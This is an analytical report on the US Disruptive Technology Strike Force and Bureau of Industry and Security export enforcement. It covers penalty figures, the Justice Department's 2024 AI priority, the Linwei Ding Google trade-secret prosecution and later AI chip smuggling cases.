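BIS had about 150 enforcement agents and 40 analysts. Axelrod compared that staff with the more than 32 million exports of dual-use items in 2021, or roughly 170,000 exports per person. The ratio overstates the difficulty, because most of those exports were legal and the Strike Force could also draw on the FBI and other agencies. Axelrod still concluded that "there's just no possible way we can protect U.S. technology through investigation alone."

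He also pointed out that each investigation BIS took on kept it from doing another. To guide that choice, BIS began tracking the share of its cases that involved a priority technology, buyer or use. That share rose from 70 percent to more than 85 percent in a year, which shows that agents were spending their time on their managers' priorities. The target was fairly easy to hit, though, because a case qualified on any one of the three grounds and the priority uses included categories as broad as military modernisation and human rights abuses.

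Other evidence suggests that the first-year cases covered a small part of the illegal trade. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added 16 addresses in Hong Kong and Turkey to the Entity List, saying they housed hundreds of shell companies that had diverted more than $130 million in high-priority goods to Russia. The Brooklyn defendants, who ran one of the larger schemes in the tally, shipped a little over $7 million in goods. In March 2026 prosecutors accused three people of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China.

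A report by Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that BIS had approved sensitive exports to China too readily and had been reluctant to penalise companies, according to a newsletter from the freight firm ICAT Logistics (2024). McCaul wanted BIS to refuse nearly all licences for controlled technology going to China. His complaint about licensing concerns a policy over which the Strike Force had no say, and it does not measure diversion. His complaint about penalties is easier to check, and apart from Seagate the figures for 2023 and 2024 rather support it.

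### Deterrence and the larger cases to come

The officials argued that a few visible cases would change the behavior of many companies. At the anniversary event in Phoenix, Axelrod predicted "bigger ticket corporate resolutions in 2024" and said large penalties would persuade companies to spend more on compliance. Export Compliance Daily's *Expect 'Bigger Ticket' Corporate Cases This Year, BIS Official Says* (2024) also reported that the Justice Department had hired two leaders in its National Security Division specifically to bring corporate cases.

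Deterrence is hard to observe because shipments that companies decide not to make leave no record. The best evidence Axelrod offered was that significant voluntary disclosures rose by nearly 70 percent between the 18 months before a BIS policy announcement and the 18 months after it. BIS had announced that it would punish a company more heavily if it knew about a serious violation and chose not to disclose it. Axelrod did not give the underlying numbers.

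An increase that large is probably meaningful, but it can't be credited to the Strike Force with much confidence. BIS announced the disclosure policy in April 2023, within days of the Seagate penalty, and a $300 million fine alone could have frightened companies into reporting. Companies were also subject to more rules in the later period. The October 2022 controls on advanced chips, for example, applied for all of it but for only about a third of the earlier period.

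The big corporate penalties did not come in 2024. BIS imposed about $10 million in administrative penalties that year, more than half of it on TE Connectivity, a manufacturer of connectors and sensors. The company paid $5.8 million for shipping low-level items to parties tied to China's hypersonics, drone and military electronics programmes. BIS credited the penalty to the Strike Force, but TE Connectivity had disclosed the violations itself. The case fits the officials' argument about disclosure better than the picture of cells uncovering hidden networks.

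Other penalties were smaller. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries paid $500,000 after sending $17.1 million of silicon wafers to a Chinese company on the Entity List. Integra Technologies agreed to a $3.3 million penalty, $1.5 million of it suspended, over $6.7 million of transistors and related parts that went to Russian customers. In both cases the penalty was less than the value of the goods, so it is doubtful that other companies learned the lesson Axelrod had in mind.

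The larger cases came after he left. The penalties against Cadence in 2025 and Applied Materials in 2026 are much closer to what he had predicted. Corporate investigations of that size usually take years, so he may have been wrong mainly about the timing. In its report, BIS does not credit the Strike Force with either penalty.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported an 18-fold rise in civil and criminal penalties between 2024 and 2025, which its new leadership presented as a break with the past. Like Axelrod's 50 percent, that figure depends heavily on the starting point. Administrative penalties rose from about $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, but they had been $303.4 million in fiscal year 2023. In each of the three years, a single company accounted for most of the total.

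## What did it mean to make AI the top priority, and did AI cases follow?

Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco announced the AI priority in a speech at the University of Oxford on 14 February 2024 (*Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*). She said the Strike Force would now place AI "at the very top of its enforcement priority list" because it was "the ultimate disruptive technology".

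The announcement took up three sentences of a long speech, much of which was about elections and the department's own use of AI. Monaco had not mentioned AI when she spoke to the Strike Force's members in Phoenix a week earlier, which is odd if she had already settled on the new priority. The Department of Justice's *Readout of Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco’s Trip to London* is also milder than the speech. It says the Strike Force "will prioritize AI in its enforcement actions", which leaves room for other priorities of equal rank.

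Monaco also promised at Oxford that federal prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences for crimes that the misuse of AI made significantly more dangerous. She compared AI to guns, whose use in a crime already lengthens many sentences. That promise applied to the whole department and concerned criminals who use AI as a tool, while the Strike Force's job was to stop people from stealing or smuggling the technology itself.

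Lawyers tended not to distinguish between the two. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Initiative to Combat AI-Assisted Crime* (2024) puts the Strike Force's priority under the heading of AI-assisted crime. In *DOJ Puts AI in the Hot Seat*, Stellmach, Jehl and colleagues (2024) took it to mean that the Strike Force would watch for foreign actors misusing AI. Monaco had invited that reading by saying the aim was to make sure nobody used AI to threaten national security.

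### What the cells could charge

The speech created no new offence, budget or numerical target. Monaco argued that existing law was a firm foundation for dealing with AI. She cited Frank Easterbrook, a judge who argued in 1996 that the internet didn't need its own body of law any more than horses did. The cells would therefore have to bring any AI case under the laws they were already using.

AI chips were the most obvious target. In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips and restricted exports of equipment for making advanced chips. The chip limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023, a few months before Monaco spoke, BIS dropped the connection-speed test and relied on measures of processing power,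 which covered Nvidia's China versions. It also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, to make it harder to route chips to China through them.

Strike force cells could also pursue cases involving chipmaking equipment. In October 2024 a Chinese national pleaded guilty to illegally exporting a semiconductor manufacturing machine to a company on the Entity List. Axelrod said the company was listed for its ties to the Chinese military. Whether this was an AI case depends on what the machine was for, since most chips aren't used for AI. Prosecutors could use trade secret law in cases involving AI software and chip designs.

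Stellmach and colleagues, of the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, doubted that much would change. They noted that prosecutors often lack technical resources and said "only time will tell" whether the speech signalled future enforcement or was just "remarks on a trendy topic". Debevoise asked only when prosecutors would seek the longer sentences and whether companies would face harsher penalties too.

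### The Google trade secrets case

An AI case came three weeks after the speech. On 6 March 2024, agents in Newark, California, arrested Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google software engineer. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* credits the Strike Force with coordinating the action. Fortune (2024) reported the arrest alongside Monaco's promise about AI.

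Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains large AI models. According to the indictment, he began taking files in May 2022. He copied material into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, which evaded Google's leak detection. Within a year he had uploaded more than 500 files, covering the design of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

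He was looking for work in China at the same time. In June 2022 an early-stage Chinese company offered to make him chief technology officer, and he later spent five months in China, where he took part in its fundraising meetings. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to offer a platform for training AI models. One of its documents cited experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In December 2023, while he was in China, another employee scanned his badge at a Google building so he would appear to be at work.

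Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. The Department of Justice (2025) again credited the Strike Force. Espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with ten for theft, and prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Ding argued that the espionage charges were invalid because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the statute did not require this and let the charges go to trial.

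In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. Prosecutors presented evidence that he intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. They also relied on his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. In the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. The department did not mention the Strike Force this time.

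The espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. In June, Chhabria rejected a request for a new trial over jury selection, but on 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his ruling that nothing at trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

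On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The prison term is two days shorter than the one Liming Li received for stealing measurement software.

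The State Department then sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to an October report by Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google*. MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* that Ding was appealing his conviction at the time.

The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes what remains of the case against Ding as theft, "serious but ordinary". That is fair as a legal description, but the stolen technology was more central to the AI race than anything in the first-year tally. The case is good evidence that the Strike Force worked on AI in 2024, but not that Monaco's priority changed anything. Ding's uploads had ended in 2023 and a grand jury indicted him only 20 days after her speech, so investigators must have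 been working on the case before she spoke.

### The rest of 2024

None of the five cases that the Justice Department announced in September 2024 concerned AI. Perkins Coie's summaries describe two cases about aircraft parts and one each about drone electronics, laser welding machines and aerospace software. The software case is the closest to AI because it involves source code, but the code was for industrial and military uses such as developing missiles. Seven months was too short for a new priority to produce many indictments, so these cases reflect what the cells were investigating before the speech more than how they responded to it.

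In its list of enforcement actions for 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security described only one, Ding's arrest, as involving AI. In December Axelrod gave quantum computing, advanced semiconductors and hypersonics (weapons and vehicles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound) as examples of the technologies that the Strike Force put first. Advanced semiconductors include AI chips, so his list still covered AI indirectly. But one would expect the Strike Force's co-leader to name AI itself if it had been the top priority for ten months.

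Axelrod did mention AI when he said the Strike Force had nominated more than 20 parties to the Entity List for their part in China's AI and quantum programmes. In its review a few weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security counted 22 nominations for 2024 and tied all of them to quantum technology, without mentioning AI.

These are probably the same parties. Axelrod was counting from the Strike Force's launch, so his "over 20" should include the 22 from 2024 and few if any AI companies beyond them. Some of the 22 may have worked on both technologies. They were a small share of the more than 340 parties that BIS's enforcement staff got onto the list that year.

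The Commerce Department focused more on AI in later listings. CyberScoop reported that under Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, the department restricted exports to another group of Chinese entities, partly to keep China's government from acquiring the computing power to build military AI systems.

### Chip smuggling cases in 2025 and 2026

No first-year case involved AI chips, but they became a regular subject of prosecution after Trump took office in January 2025. By 17 November 2026, his administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to a statement the Department of Justice (2026) issued jointly with the Commerce Department. The statement does not name the defendants.

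The table lists two prosecutions from 2026 and one investigation that had not led to charges when the departments issued their statement.

| Date | Subject | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | A co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others | $2.5 billion of servers (alleged) | Charged |
| October 2026 | Greg Lui, owner of EarthMade Computer | More than $300 million of servers (alleged) | Arrested and charged |
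| November 2026 | Megaspeed, a Singaporean company | $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia (reported), of which an unknown share may have reached China | Under criminal investigation |

Agents arrested Lui, who owns a computer supplier near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026 on charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he and others bought restricted servers, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore with false papers naming permitted buyers, and re-exported them to China without licences. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that he allegedly bought 27 servers in one order for about $7.6 million. At that price, the alleged $300 million total would buy roughly 1,000 servers.

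The agencies involved had hardly changed since the Strike Force's first year. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) quotes officials from the National Security Division, the Los Angeles prosecutors' office, the FBI, BIS and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, all of which had belonged to the Strike Force.

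The Megaspeed investigation began in 2024, when the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for the diversion of sensitive semiconductors. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments credited their current leaders in their statement and did not mention the Strike Force.

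Officials rarely discuss an open investigation at such length. They did so in this case because Megaspeed had become part of a scandal around Jensen Huang, who had just stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive. On 16 November, a day before the statement, BIS issued a rule that *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the first policy response to the scandal.

The rule restricts the supply of AI chips to outside data centres in more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. It also requires new licences for advanced AI chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that companies with pending sales had 90 days to get the licences. Anyone using the route prosecutors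 describe in Lui's case would now need a licence for the first leg, to Malaysia or Singapore. BIS could therefore examine the buyer before the servers left the United States, although a smuggler could still lie on the application.

### Why the chip cases came when they did

The tighter controls probably explain most of the increase. Before October 2022, a company could generally sell such servers to ordinary commercial buyers in China without a licence, so prosecutors would have had no export offence to charge. The controls also made the chips harder to get in China, which gave smugglers a reason to supply them. Several of the Strike Force's first-year cases had taken years to go from conduct to charges. Lui's alleged sales took place in 2023 and 2024, so on that pattern chip cases were likely to appear in 2025 and 2026 even if Monaco had never given her speech.

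Her priority may have helped. The Megaspeed investigation came from monitoring for diverted chips, which is what one would expect from an agency that had put AI first. But the departments did not say which month the investigation began or connect it to the priority. There is also some evidence that the priority did not help enough. EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024. If so, one of the larger known smuggling schemes was operating near Los Angeles, where the Strike Force had a cell, while AI was supposed to be its top priority. Agents may already have been investigating, but they did not stop it in time.

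The Trump administration can take credit for pursuing the charges it brought, but Commerce opened the Megaspeed investigation before Trump returned to office, and the November 2026 rule came too late to account for any of the 17 defendants. When agents opened the six investigations would be a better guide to what led to the cases than when the charges were brought. Monaco's priority would look more important than it does now if most of the investigations began soon after February 2024, but the controls would be the more likely cause if they began steadily from late 2022 onwards.
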